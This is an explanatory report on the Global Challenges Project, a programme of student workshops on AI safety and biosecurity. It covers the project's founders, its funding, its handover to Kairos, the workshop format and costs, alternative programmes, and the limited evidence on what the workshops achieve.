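# The Global Challenges Project: student workshops on existential risk and AI safety

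## Who started the Global Challenges Project, who runs it and who pays for it

The Global Challenges Project (GCP) runs three-day residential workshops that introduce university students to AI safety and biosecurity. It is unrelated to the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation. AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Biosecurity is work to prevent or contain dangerous biological events, especially engineered pandemics. Both fields relate to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

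GCP grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement and community that tries to find and do what helps others most. Students often first meet that community through a university group, a student-run society devoted to EA or to AI safety. GCP does field-building, which means it brings people into a field, trains them and connects them with each other, but doesn't do the field's research.

Four people from the EA community started the project in 2021. Kairos, an AI safety field-building nonprofit, has run it since 2026. Most of the documented funding came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The project's staff, purpose and parent organisation have all changed, so praise or criticism of GCP from one period may not apply to another.

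### The founders and their first year

GCP began as a small team without a settled name. In spring 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that build up the EA community, gave Emma Abele, James Aung, Bella Forristal and Henry Sleight $139,200 in two grants. Most of the larger grant paid the salaries of Abele and Aung, who worked full-time, and Forristal and Sleight, who worked half-time. The smaller grant funded about ten student group organizers to live together in Oxford for the summer, covering their travel and a stipend.

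Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager who assessed the team, explained the reasoning in the EA Infrastructure Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report. Abele had led the EA group at Brown University and Aung the one at Oxford, and both groups were reputed to be among the most successful anywhere. Aung had also co-developed a career mentoring programme for students, and Abele had run a projects programme across several colleges. Abele mentions founding the Brown group on a forum profile, along with working on EA Virtual Programs, which runs introductory courses online.

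The fund cared about student groups because they had been one of the main sources of highly engaged EA members. Shlegeris wanted the groups' organisers to have good introductory talks, ready-made workshop material, and events where they could learn from each other. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main support organisation, was already working on this, but Shlegeris thought it important enough for several teams to try at once. His test for renewing the grant was whether group leaders found the team helpful and whether its material was good.

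The fund renewed its support twice. The second round of money for the team, by then called the Student Career Team, included about $10,000 for a cost overrun on the Oxford summer. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reported "solid evidence" that the summer had produced a lot of value, but did not describe that evidence. In the same round, the fund paid another $25,000 for Jake McKinnon to live with the organisers in Oxford. He had a record of helping organisers understand EA ideas more deeply.

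The name Global Challenges Project came into use around the end of 2021. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a team led by Abele, Aung and Sleight. By then the team had taken over EA Books Direct, a book distribution scheme, and was advising university groups and managing some of them directly.

So Aung belongs among the founders as much as Abele does, because Aung was on the team from the first grant and was still one of its leaders when it took its present name. Forristal also belongs among the founders. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, where Forristal is now director of growth, describes Forristal on its *Meet the team* page as part of GCP's "co-founding team". There is almost no public information about who led GCP between 2022 and the handover to Kairos.

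### The grants, and what they bought

Seven grants to GCP or its founding team have a clear funder, amount and purpose. The EA Infrastructure Fund made the first four, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made the last three.

| Date | Amount | What it paid for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | $84,000 | A year of the founding team's work, mostly salaries | EA Infrastructure Fund |
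| Spring 2021 | $55,200 | The Oxford summer for group organisers | EA Infrastructure Fund |
| May–August 2021 | $105,318 | Expansion, and the summer's cost overrun | Daniel and colleagues |
| September–December 2021 | $174,000 | The core team, plus salaries and expenses for the university groups it managed | Daniel and colleagues |
| March 2023 | $687,589 | EA community building, including a summer programme for group leaders and a mentorship scheme | Open Philanthropy |
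| March 2024 | $441,000 | Student workshops on reducing risks from AI and biotechnology | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2024 | $496,000 | Student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |

Open Philanthropy's three grants total $1,624,589 and the fund's four total $418,518, or just over $2 million combined. This excludes at least one other grant. Longterm Wiki's *Global Challenges Project* page, part of an online database of grants, lists $50,000 from July 2022. The entry appears twice, without a funder or purpose, so it could be one grant or two.

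The purpose of the grants changed between March 2023 and March 2024. Until then, funders paid GCP to help the people who recruit and teach students, with a summer programme for group leaders and mentoring for newer members of the community. From 2024 they paid it to teach students directly, and the description of the work no longer mentioned effective altruism. These dates show only when the funding changed, and GCP may well have held workshops before it had a grant specifically for them.

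Open Philanthropy's aim hardly changed. It placed both the 2023 and 2024 grants under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, which suggests that it saw the workshops as a new way to pursue the same goal. The shift to workshops matters more for judging GCP's record, because the fund managers' enthusiasm in 2021 was for services to student organisers and is weak evidence about a three-day workshop for students.

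Open Philanthropy's renewals are better evidence, since the November 2024 grant went to the same activity as the one before it. But the funder published only two sentences on each grant, without results or reasons, so a reader can infer little more than that it was satisfied enough to pay again.

The two funders were not fully independent of each other. Daniel and colleagues noted in 2021 that the EA Infrastructure Fund had received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy and expected to need more. They also described the fund's default policy of not funding organisations that already had Open Philanthropy grants and meant to apply there again. That policy would explain why the fund's grants to GCP stopped when Open Philanthropy's began, although neither funder has given it as the reason. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, backed Open Philanthropy and lists the March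 2024 grant among its own.

### The handover to Kairos

The Global Challenges Project (2024) advertised six workshops for 2025: three in Oxford, two in Boston and one in Berkeley. On 18 November 2025, Kairos announced on the EA Forum (2025), effective altruism's main discussion site, that it was taking over the project.

Kairos had started only in mid-2024, but it already ran a support programme for AI safety university groups and a remote research mentorship programme. One of its co-directors, Agustín Covarrubias, co-wrote the announcement and had previously led support for AI safety groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

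Topaz, the Kairos staff member who posted the announcement, explained the change only by saying that GCP's former leaders had "accepted other opportunities", without naming them or saying where they went. Topaz called the programme successful and cost-effective, citing data that Kairos had seen but did not include in the post. This account comes from the programme's new owner, which had just decided to adopt it, and the former leaders' own account is missing.

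Kairos also expected participants to move between the workshops, the student groups and the research programme. It thought in-person workshops were a good entry point for generalists, who contribute mainly through operations, management, communication or starting projects rather than through research.

The workshops paused during the move, and Kairos expected to hold the next one in March or April 2026. It did not say whether the Oxford workshop scheduled for 19–22 December 2025, a month after the announcement, would still go ahead. Applications were open again by the spring, when the Effective Altruism opportunities board listed a Kairos workshop in Oxford with a deadline of 21 May 2026.

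Kairos had meanwhile advertised for someone to run the project. *Director of Global Challenges Project* offered $90,000 to $150,000 a year, with applications due by 14 December 2025 and a start in January. The director would recruit and interview applicants, make the final choice of participants, give the core talks on AI safety and biosecurity, and be the main person on site, while contractors would book the venues and catering. The director would also run workshops for leaders of AI safety groups, help with Kairos's other programmes, and travel every month or two.

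Under that job description, the person hired would largely decide who got into a workshop and what they heard there. Kairos has not publicly named the person it chose, and its later funding announcement describes the project without mentioning a director.

### The $50 million commitment

GCP's finances are now part of those of Kairos, a much larger organisation. Kairos (2026) announced that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, and called this one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building. Coefficient Giving's three grants to GCP total about a thirtieth of that sum. Its earlier grants to Kairos were also small. Longterm Wiki lists $886,285 in October 2024 (*Kairos Project* page) and $195,000 in June 2025 (*Grant* record).

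The $50 million is for Kairos as a whole, not just GCP. Kairos also supports university groups, runs the research mentorship programme and a residency for generalists, and plans an incubator for new organisations. In a job advertisement, it put the funding for its university group programme at $9.5 million over two years. It has published no such figure for GCP, so outsiders can't work out what a workshop costs from the $50 million total.

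Kairos wants to expand the workshops, according to the announcement. It had three staff in January 2026 and twelve by the time of the announcement, and it was aiming for eighteen by the end of the year. Two of the new jobs were for GCP. A programme manager would design and lead new kinds of workshop, and a second hire would handle outreach and venues and run events. The manager's post was listed on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* with a deadline of 25 September 2026. Its salary started at $140,000, well above the bottom of the director's range less than a year earlier.

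The extra staff are partly for new workshops that Kairos plans to run for people in mid-career, people interested specifically in biosecurity and narrower groups it has yet to specify. It decided to run these after concluding, in early 2026, that the field had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers, and that short in-person workshops were the best method it knew for getting people who already know about AI safety to start working on it full-time. Both conclusions are Kairos's own, and it presented them when announcing funding to act on them. Across its programmes, Kairos expected to hold six in-person workshops between June and November 2026, with about 30 people at each.

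One commenter on the announcement wished the team luck but warned that it was taking on too many new directions at once and probably overestimating how clear the criteria for success were in each. The commenter also advised Kairos to be ready to lay people off if it grew too fast to manage. The worry is fair for GCP in particular, which has changed hands, paused, restarted and begun to expand within about a year.

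Kairos also thanked Coefficient Giving's team for global catastrophic risk capacity building, and Asya Bergal by name, for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. The funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had paid for GCP's workshops under the same programme area. It has therefore backed the workshops under both their old and new leaders, and has helped decide what they become. A second large funder would bring an independent judgement that GCP currently lacks. A small donor would need to ask Kairos what an extra gift would pay for that $25 million a year does not.

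## How a workshop runs, from application to the last day

A GCP workshop lasts a long weekend. Students live together at one venue, hear introductions to AI safety and biosecurity, talk with people who work in those fields, and think about what to do next. GCP's calls for applicants describe this only in general terms, but its job advertisements give more detail because new staff have to know who does what and when.

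### Who can apply, and how GCP chooses

For 2025, the Global Challenges Project wanted students aged 18 or over who had already shown some interest in AI safety and biosecurity. It invited students who thought the risks deserved serious consideration but weren't sure how high a priority they were, students who had read introductory material but didn't know what to do next, and people who already wanted to work in either field and were planning a career. Undergraduates and graduate students could apply from anywhere in the world, according to the listing for its *October Workshop* in Boston.

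The Global Challenges Project recommends that complete newcomers spend time on introductory material about AI and biological risks before applying, so that they get more out of meeting experts.

The application form takes 15 to 30 minutes. According to *Events Associate*, a summer 2025 job advertisement from the Global Challenges Project (GCP), staff then read the applications, interview candidates and choose the participants, mostly six to eight weeks before the workshop. GCP expected this to take about 30 hours. Staff send acceptances, rejections and waitlist offers between six and two weeks before the start. Effective Altruism's opportunities board said some applicants for the June 2026 workshop might have a short interview, so Kairos seems to have kept at least the interviews.

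GCP told applicants that a rejection was no reason to stop exploring these fields, because it chose the people most likely to benefit at their present stage. That is probably true, but the selectors also look for promise. GCP's job advertisement mentioned reaching "high-potential students", and Kairos, in its 2026 advertisement for a programme manager, described workshops for "exceptional people". An applicant can't tell from a rejection which consideration decided it. Still, the selectors have only a half-hour form and perhaps a short conversation to go on, so a rejection is weak evidence about a student's ability. Neither GCP's calls nor its job advertisements give the number of applicants, so the odds of getting in are unknown.

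### What it costs, and who gets help with travel

In 2025 a place cost $35, including meals and accommodation during the workshop. Donors pay for nearly everything, since thirty participants would bring in only $1,050, about a quarter of the $4,000 to $5,000 that GCP offered its events associate for each workshop.

GCP's documents are inconsistent about the fee. *Our travel support policy*, an undated GCP page, says there is no admission ticket. The page may be older than the fee, since at least one early workshop was free. The opportunities board's listings for 2026 don't mention a fee, so applicants may want to check before they budget.

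For most students, travel will cost far more than the workshop ticket. GCP may reimburse economy flights, trains, buses and petrol for some students who couldn't otherwise come, but it rarely covers taxis and never covers food or lodging outside the workshop dates. Students can request travel support on the application form without lowering their chance of admission, though GCP may offer them a place without it. GCP advises people to apply to the nearest workshop, which improves their chances of getting support.

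The 2025 call tied support to where a student was travelling from:

| Workshop | Regions eligible for travel support in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Boston | North and South America |
| Oxford | Europe, Africa and Oceania |
| Berkeley | North America, South America and Oceania |

Asia isn't on the list for any of the three. A student in India or Singapore could apply but, going by the call's wording, couldn't request help with the fare. The call doesn't explain why Asia is left out.

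GCP offered to pay ordinary visa fees for almost everyone who needed a visa, even people whose travel request it had turned down, and to write a supporting letter. It very rarely paid for expedited visas, and an applicant who gets a decision two weeks before a workshop may not have time to get an ordinary one. It therefore helps to apply early and ask for an early decision.

### Where and when the workshops have taken place

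GCP has advertised more workshops than the public record can confirm. The table lists those with a known place or date.

| Date | Place | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thanksgiving, probably 2022 | Berkeley | GCP advertised it |
| January 2024 | Probably Boston | A participant described it |
| Weekend of 18 October 2024 | Boston | A student group advertised it |
| 17–20 January 2025 | Boston | In GCP's plan for 2025 |
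| 28–31 March 2025 | Oxford | In GCP's plan for 2025 |
| 11–14 July 2025 | Oxford | In GCP's plan for 2025 |
| 17–20 October 2025 | Boston | GCP first planned it for 10–13 October |
| November 2025 | Berkeley | In GCP's plan, without exact dates |
| 19–22 December 2025 | Oxford | In GCP's plan, but Kairos announced a pause in November |
| 19–22 June 2026 | Oxford | Kairos advertised it |
| After 5 August 2026 | Washington, D.C. and the Bay Area | Kairos advertised them |

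The notice for the Thanksgiving workshop, *Global Challenges Project—Existential Risk Workshop*, gives an application deadline of 23 October but no year. The year may have been 2022, because all the deadlines in GCP's 2025 plan fell on Sundays, and 23 October was a Sunday in 2022 but not in 2021 or 2023. If so, GCP was offering workshops more than a year before its first known grant specifically for them. The participant's account of January 2024 is stronger evidence that the workshops came before that grant.

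GCP most likely ran four workshops in 2025 instead of the planned six. In a summer job advertisement, it called the October event in Boston its next one, which fits with the first three having gone ahead but doesn't prove it. The October workshop was postponed by a week and its application deadline was extended from 31 August to 7 September, which suggests the team was still preparing to hold it. The last two workshops are less likely to have taken place. Applications for the December workshop in Oxford were due on 9 November, nine days before Topaz announced that the workshops would pause while Kairos took over.

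The Oxford workshop in June 2026 was apparently the first Kairos advertised after the pause. Its format seemed similar to that of earlier workshops, with three residential days for university students, running from Friday to Monday. Washington, D.C. was a new location. The listing on Effective Altruism's opportunities board gave a deadline of 5 August for the Washington and Bay Area workshops but no workshop dates.

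### What happens over the three days

GCP assigned every participant reading before the workshop so that people from different backgrounds would arrive knowing the basics of both fields. Its wider list of recommended resources also has a section on existential risk.

The Global Challenges Project's Oxford listing, *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*, gave the usual attendance as 20 to 35. The *Events Associate* advertisement required staff to be on site from 9 a.m. on Friday until 10 a.m. on Monday, and to work from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m. So the programme runs from Friday to Sunday, although the published dates cover four days.

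Kairos gave the clearest outline of the workshop's content when it advertised for a director in late 2025. The workshop begins with scope sensitivity and "taking ideas seriously". Scope sensitivity means caring about a problem in proportion to its size, so that a threat to a million people counts for far more than a threat to a thousand. Taking ideas seriously roughly means being willing to act on an argument one finds convincing. AI safety and biosecurity then get a day each, with an introductory talk, presentations by guest speakers from organisations in the field, and social activities in between.

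Starting with those two ideas affects the later arguments. Much of the case for working on existential risk depends on the enormous number of people who would be affected, so a student who accepts scope sensitivity on the first day has already accepted an important premise. This isn't underhand, since a workshop has to start somewhere. But the best time to question whether numbers should count for so much is at the beginning, when the group is discussing exactly that.

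GCP's staff divided the programme into an Opening Session, Field Overviews, Key Sessions and Activities. The overviews are presumably the introductions to AI safety and biosecurity. GCP wanted the sessions and social activities to help participants sort out their doubts about careers, learn what jobs exist in the two fields and get to know each other. A new events associate would usually begin by leading Activities and Key Sessions.

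The associate was to spend half of their time on site presenting, a quarter on operations, and a quarter supporting participants outside the sessions. In that last quarter, the associate would talk through whatever was holding participants back, suggest resources and next steps, and arrange one-to-one meetings with guest speakers.

A short account by one participant, Smith (2024), in *Apply for Global Challenges Project's fall workshop in Boston by Sep 8*, supports this description. Smith attended the January 2024 workshop with three others from Williams College in Massachusetts. Four experts presented their research and then "hung around for hours to chat". Smith also recalled a weekend of fascinating group and one-to-one conversations with accomplished people from around the world, and praised the event planning and the vegan food.

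Smith recommends the workshop warmly, but was writing for the college's EA group to persuade other members to apply. The useful detail is that the experts stayed around after their talks. If the workshop was the usual size, there was one expert for every five to nine students. Few undergraduates get that much time with working researchers. The account doesn't cover how the organisers handled disagreement or what Smith did afterwards.

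### From "existential risk" to "AI safety and biosecurity"

The early Berkeley notice invited "students interested in effective altruism to think seriously about existential risk". By August 2024, Smith was calling the event a workshop on AI safety and biosecurity, and GCP used the same words in its call for 2025. The subject had hardly changed, because the Berkeley workshop was also about risks from AI and biotechnology, but the invitation now named fields in which a student could get a job rather than a problem to think about.

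The newer wording also makes the link with effective altruism (EA) less obvious, but in 2025 GCP still recruited through EA university groups, among other networks, and told applicants they would meet students who thought seriously about EA. It also wanted its events associate to be motivated to put EA principles into practice. A student with no interest in the movement could still learn plenty at a workshop, but should expect to hear its ideas and meet its members, and anyone who recommends GCP to students should tell them this.

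### Choices for anyone copying the format

The workshop covers AI safety and biosecurity in three days, which leaves little time for either. One day is enough to explain why people worry about engineered pandemics and what biosecurity workers do, but hardly enough to test the arguments. This format suits students who haven't chosen between the fields better than those already set on AI safety, who spend a third of the workshop on biosecurity.

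*Context Week*, a narrower programme run by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, concentrated on AI. It brought 24 people to Berkeley from 31 August to 3 September 2026. Participants read primary sources, discussed them in small groups and compared strategies for responding to advanced AI. Some already worked in the field, which would make it easier to go beyond the basics. Kairos seems to see the appeal of specialising, given its plans for a biosecurity workshop. Covering both fields is probably better for undecided first-year students, but one field is the better choice for people who have already taken an introductory course.

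Debate and career advice also compete for time, and GCP's mixed audience makes the conflict worse. Students who doubt that these risks deserve priority need to hear the strongest objections and have time to think about them, while students who are already convinced want to know which jobs exist and how to get one. If career planning starts too early, the doubtful students may feel that the organisers have already answered the question for everyone, which bears on whether the workshops put pressure on students.

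BlueDot held debates in which participants argued for assigned positions, whether or not they agreed with them. Later, it had them write career memos setting out their options, open questions and possible next steps. Assigning positions is simple to copy, and it makes disagreement easier because nobody has to present an unpopular view as their own. Kairos's outline of the GCP programme mentions no such debate and no speaker who argues against giving existential risks priority. An organiser copying the GCP format should add a debate or such a speaker before the career sessions.

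Because the workshops are small, with 20 to 35 people each, six a year reach only 120 to 210 students. Larger groups would reach more students at a lower cost each, but they would leave less time for the long conversations with experts that Smith valued, and staff could arrange fewer introductions. When more strong candidates applied in 2026, Kairos kept the workshops small and held them more often, which requires more staff and more guest speakers willing to give up a weekend.

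GCP budgeted only about three hours per workshop for targeted outreach to EA groups and similar networks. This is an efficient way to find students who have done the introductory reading, but it mostly reaches people who already belong to a group or know someone who does. An early autumn deadline can narrow the pool of applicants further. Smith regretted that the deadline for the October 2024 workshop, 8 September, came before the college's club fair and the EA group's first dinner, so the group couldn't recruit new members for it in person. The next year's deadline was 7 September. Moving an autumn workshop to November would give student groups time to tell their newest members about it, at no extra cost.

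## What participants do before and after a workshop

A GCP workshop is an early step towards working in AI safety. Participants should already know the basics, but they don't need experience in the field. Afterwards they still need something to show an employer, which three days of talks and conversations won't provide.

### The route from student to employee

Many people start in a university group. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on careers.

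New members usually join a reading group first. At MIT it lasts eight weeks, according to the *Get Involved* page of the student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). About ten students and two facilitators meet weekly over dinner, and there is no homework. They discuss how AI could cause harm, what researchers and governments are doing about it, and careers.

Only 37 of the top 100 US universities have an AI safety group, by Chin and Rodskog's count. Students elsewhere have to start with an online course, such as BlueDot's, or read on their own. Smith's college, Williams, is on the list of schools without a group, so GCP reaches some students at these schools.

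Aspiring researchers then have a fairly clear path. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, which Kairos published in April 2026, lists the usual steps as a BlueDot course, then ARENA, SPAR, MATS and a junior research job. ARENA is a hands-on curriculum in machine learning for safety research, and SPAR is Kairos's part-time research programme. MATS is a ten-week research fellowship that pays $5,000 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. GCP isn't one of these steps, and a student who is already sure about technical research doesn't need it.

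Generalists have no such path. They typically run a strong university group and then hope a field-building organisation hires them. According to *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them*, a guide from August 2026, the biggest loss of potential generalists happens between learning about the field and building enough of a record to get into a fellowship. A GCP workshop comes just before this stage. The guide recommends GCP for meeting people, and a good contact may lead to a first project, but the participant still has to do it.

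Some participants could go home and start a university group. Chin and Rodskog mention GCP as one of the few ways a student at a university without a group might hear about help for founders. But members of a strong group can find jobs without GCP. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in a year, though they call that year an outlier.

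One commenter on Kairos's funding announcement worried that training more safety researchers could speed up AI companies, because the companies need some safety work in order to advance. A university organiser replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome and helps them think about whether to work at an AI company. The organiser also argued that safety research is so neglected that gaining one safety researcher would be worth accidentally training one person who goes on to make AI more capable. The commenter wasn't persuaded, and wanted a serious programme to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse.

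### The Kairos programmes around GCP

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs participants with experienced mentors for three-month projects. The work is remote and usually takes 5 to 20 hours a week, so a student can do it alongside a degree. The spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, including biosecurity projects for the first time. Applicants don't need research experience, although some projects require particular skills.

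SPAR has become harder to get into. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications are weaker, but says the number of good ones has also risen.

Pathfinder supports students anywhere in the world who lead an AI safety group or plan to found one. These students need to know enough to explain the main concerns about AI to a beginner. Pathfinder pays for expenses such as speaker events, computing and pizza, and pairs each organiser with a more experienced one. According to Kairos's *Pathfinder Fellowship* page, the pair have three weekly hour-long calls and then talk every month or two. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, though most of them still intend to become researchers.

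OASIS, the Kairos workshop for organisers, is easy to confuse with GCP because both bring students together with outside speakers for a few days. The January 2025 OASIS workshop, mentioned in *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, lasted three days in Berkeley. *AI Safety University Organizing* describes a discussion at the previous workshop, in August 2024, where about 15 organisers voted on claims about how to run a group and debated the most controversial ones.

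GCP began by serving student organisers, but OASIS now does that. Pathfinder and OASIS are better suited to students who want to run a group better, while GCP is for students deciding what to do with their own careers. Places at OASIS may depend on an invitation, since Kairos says it is for top organisers and the student group CAIAC wrote that it "was invited" in August 2025.

The Generator Residency takes much more time than the others. Kairos runs it with Constellation, which has an AI safety workspace in Berkeley. Residents work there full-time for about three months, each on their own project, with advice from experienced generalists. They receive a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. The first cohort, in summer 2026, had 27 residents. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their work, which included assisting the heads of new organisations,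 training managers and building a directory of job candidates.

Few students could go straight from a GCP workshop to Generator. Gen Stream, a London programme for people at an earlier stage, describes Generator as suited to the middle or later part of the route. Gen Stream also warns that its own cohorts may not run if too few suitable people apply. SPAR may be the more dependable next step, because in August 2026 it added projects for generalists in areas such as communications and field-building.

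### What Kairos thinks GCP is for

Kairos sees GCP both as an entry point to the field and as a way to push people who already know the field into full-time work. Topaz thought the entry point would suit generalists and people without technical skills.

These purposes suit different people. Someone with a job can change careers after a persuasive weekend, but a second-year undergraduate would have to drop out to do so. Kairos has seen more people take such risks, including leaving university, and believes this is partly why its most promising participants now start useful work within five to nine months. It based that estimate on roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top third of Pathfinder's, so a typical GCP participant shouldn't expect to move as quickly. Most undergraduates would do better to use the workshop to choose a summer project or thesis topic.

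Topaz also compared GCP with SPAR. The two cost about the same per participant, and Topaz believed that GCP's effect on each person was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's. That claim is very loose, since it would hold even if GCP had a tenth of SPAR's effect.

### Are generalists really in short supply?

Kairos's case for GCP depends partly on its view that generalists are now harder to find than researchers. In April 2026 it estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while seven programmes for other work, such as journalism, policy and starting organisations, would train about 300.

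Kairos also estimated that a few thousand people work as AI safety researchers and only a few hundred in other roles, so training for research and training for other roles are about equally common relative to the number of existing jobs. Part-time programmes also increase the research total. Kairos recently described SPAR as running two rounds a year with over 400 people in each, so SPAR alone may make up about a third of that total.

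Kairos's reports about hiring are stronger evidence. Organisations in its network told Kairos that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. Other vacancies may attract hundreds of applications, but often no more than five from people with the necessary commitment, competence and knowledge of AI safety. But Kairos didn't name the organisations, and there is little to check its account against. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what had been published by late April, found many gaps and often only outdated or unreliable sources.

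Even if Kairos is right about the shortage, it is a shortage of capable people who already understand the field. Kairos says that organisations won't give critical operational roles to untested junior people, so the shortage doesn't guarantee work for a student with no experience.

It may be quicker to teach experienced people about AI safety than to give students experience. In *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, another 2026 investigation, several participants suggested that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to develop. If so, a short workshop should help a mid-career manager more than an undergraduate, because the manager mainly lacks knowledge of the field. But one reader, who runs a career bootcamp, was surprised to hear of a shortage because the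 bootcamp already attracted many experienced people looking for such jobs. Part of the problem may be that employers and candidates don't find each other.

### The planned workshops

Kairos's plan for mid-career workshops fits this argument, and two Generator residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, have already designed something similar. Their Lateral Workshop, scheduled for 11–13 September 2026 in Berkeley, was to last three days, like a GCP workshop, and include expert talks and one-to-one conversations. It was also meant to show professionals where their existing skills would be useful, tell them about grants for changing careers, and support them afterwards. Professionals need that practical help more than most students do, because they have salaries and reputations to lose.

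Kairos has given fewer details about the biosecurity workshop. The timing makes sense because participants could go on to SPAR, which now takes biosecurity projects, or MATS, which added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026. Pathfinder and Generator still focus on AI safety. In its funding announcement, Kairos left open whether the general workshop would keep its biosecurity day.

### Two alternatives to GCP

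Students who can't get into GCP, or want something different, can choose other short programmes, such as ML4Good's eight-day residential bootcamps on AI safety (ML4Good, 2026). These used to be mainly technical, but now there is a separate track for governance and strategy, which also covers operations, media and field-building. The technical track is for people with some technical background.

*Reflections on ML4Good* describes one participant's experience of the 2024 German camp. About half of the ten days went to technical work, including an exercise in building GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. The participant recommended the camp highly but warned that nobody becomes even remotely competent in technical AI safety in ten days. They had not expected that the most valuable parts would be the time to reflect and the new friends they made.

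The other alternative is the weekend workshop that MAIA and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team hold every semester. A Carnegie Mellon University student described the late March 2026 workshop in *Are we cooked?* (2026). Students from many universities met researchers from Anthropic and the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. In one session, the speaker asked the audience to estimate the chance of AI killing over a billion people under different kinds of regulation.

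On the second day of the workshop, the student talked and thought almost without a break from 10 a.m. to 5 a.m., and later fell ill. Many speakers expected AI to automate research within a few years, which led to arguments about whether an academic career was still worthwhile. The student went home still planning to attend graduate school, but less sure of its impact, and felt alone for a few days. Others told the student they had felt the same after similar workshops.

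| | GCP | MIT–Harvard workshop | ML4Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three days | A weekend | Eight days |
| Subject | AI safety and biosecurity | AI safety | AI safety, in one of two tracks |
| Usual size | 20 to 35 | Not known | About 20 |
| Main audience | Students still exploring | Members of AI safety groups, with researchers and other professionals | People preparing for a fellowship, job or project |
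| Participant pays | $35 in 2025, plus travel | Usually nothing | Travel |
| Restrictions | Students aged 18 or over | Mostly through a student group | People living in or near the camp's region |

### Which one should a student choose?

GCP is the best choice for a politics student who has just finished a reading group and is unsure whether to work on AI, biosecurity or neither. It takes one weekend, requires no programming, and lets the student ask people in both fields about their jobs. A student who has already settled on AI policy would get more from ML4Good's governance and strategy track, which spends over twice as long on AI alone. After either workshop, a SPAR governance project would produce work to show an employer. A student who prefers organising people to writing papers would do better to help run a university group with Pathfinder's support.

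For a programmer who wants research skills, ML4Good's technical track is a better choice than GCP's programme, which has no coding. CAMBRIA, a bootcamp that MAIA helps run outside term time, is another good option. It requires only Python and introductory linear algebra, and is meant to teach participants to reproduce machine learning papers. The programmer could then apply to SPAR.

A programmer who already knows machine learning can skip the bootcamp and apply to SPAR. SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends choosing projects that match one's skills and avoiding the most competitive ones, one of which received 249 applications in autumn 2025. A weekend GCP workshop would be useful to this programmer mainly if they were still unsure whether AI safety was the right field.

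## How to judge whether the workshops work

Neither GCP nor Kairos appears to have published a survey of former participants or a report on what they did afterwards. Topaz praised GCP's record but shared none of the data behind that judgement. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, mostly from the organisations that run or fund the workshops.

### Evidence about former participants

Only one participant, Smith, seems to have recommended GCP publicly by name, and Smith mentioned no change of career plans.

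The best available figure comes from a 2023 survey by Open Philanthropy, GCP's main funder. Open Philanthropy asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. Asya Bergal, the staff member Kairos thanked for shaping its strategy, published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Seven people (2%) named GCP, six named MATS, which was then very new, 66 named 80,000 Hours, and 82 named a university group.

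Those seven people were probably not describing the present workshops, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when GCP mostly served student organisers. Bergal also warns that the funder found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruitment and training, and that respondents may have been more likely to name the funder's grantees because the funder ran the survey. But GCP advised and managed university groups in those years, so it may deserve a little of the credit that 82 people gave to their university group. The survey asked people already in the field what had influenced them, so it can't show what share of GCP's participants entered the field.

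Bergal also collected accounts from nine people whose work seemed especially valuable. Five credit a workshop or retreat, though none mentions GCP. Max Nadeau, for example, went to a small workshop in 2022, where a conversation led to a teaching job at a machine learning bootcamp. The job led to an internship at Redwood Research, and he now works for Coefficient Giving. Bergal says these cases are partly cherry-picked. They make it plausible that a few days can redirect a career by introducing a student to someone who can offer an opportunity, but they don't show how often this happens.

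### The 80 people in AI safety jobs

Kairos has published one count of people who found work, which it called a shallow retrospective. It identified around 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. Kairos went through all its past programme data and had an AI agent search for people now working in AI safety. Staff then checked each person the agent found, to confirm the job and decide whether the employer was close enough to Kairos's aims to count.

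Kairos calls the figure conservative. That is reasonable for a count of jobs, because checking the agent's matches removes mistakes but doesn't add anyone the agent missed.

However, the figure covers all of Kairos's programmes, without a breakdown, so it can't be read as a result for GCP. Most of those programmes' history also predates GCP joining. Kairos's own GCP workshops apparently began only in June 2026, so their participants had at most a few months to find a job before Kairos published the count. Kairos also didn't say how many people had been through its programmes. SPAR alone has recently taken more than 400 people a round, so 80 could be a small share.

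Kairos believes that its programmes deserve most of the credit for a large fraction of these jobs. As evidence, it cites surveys from before and after its programmes, how early it reaches people, and the many people who hadn't taken part in any other AI safety programme. The last point is weaker than it seems, because a motivated student who met only Kairos might well have found BlueDot or MATS if Kairos hadn't existed.

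### Is GCP as good as SPAR, or better?

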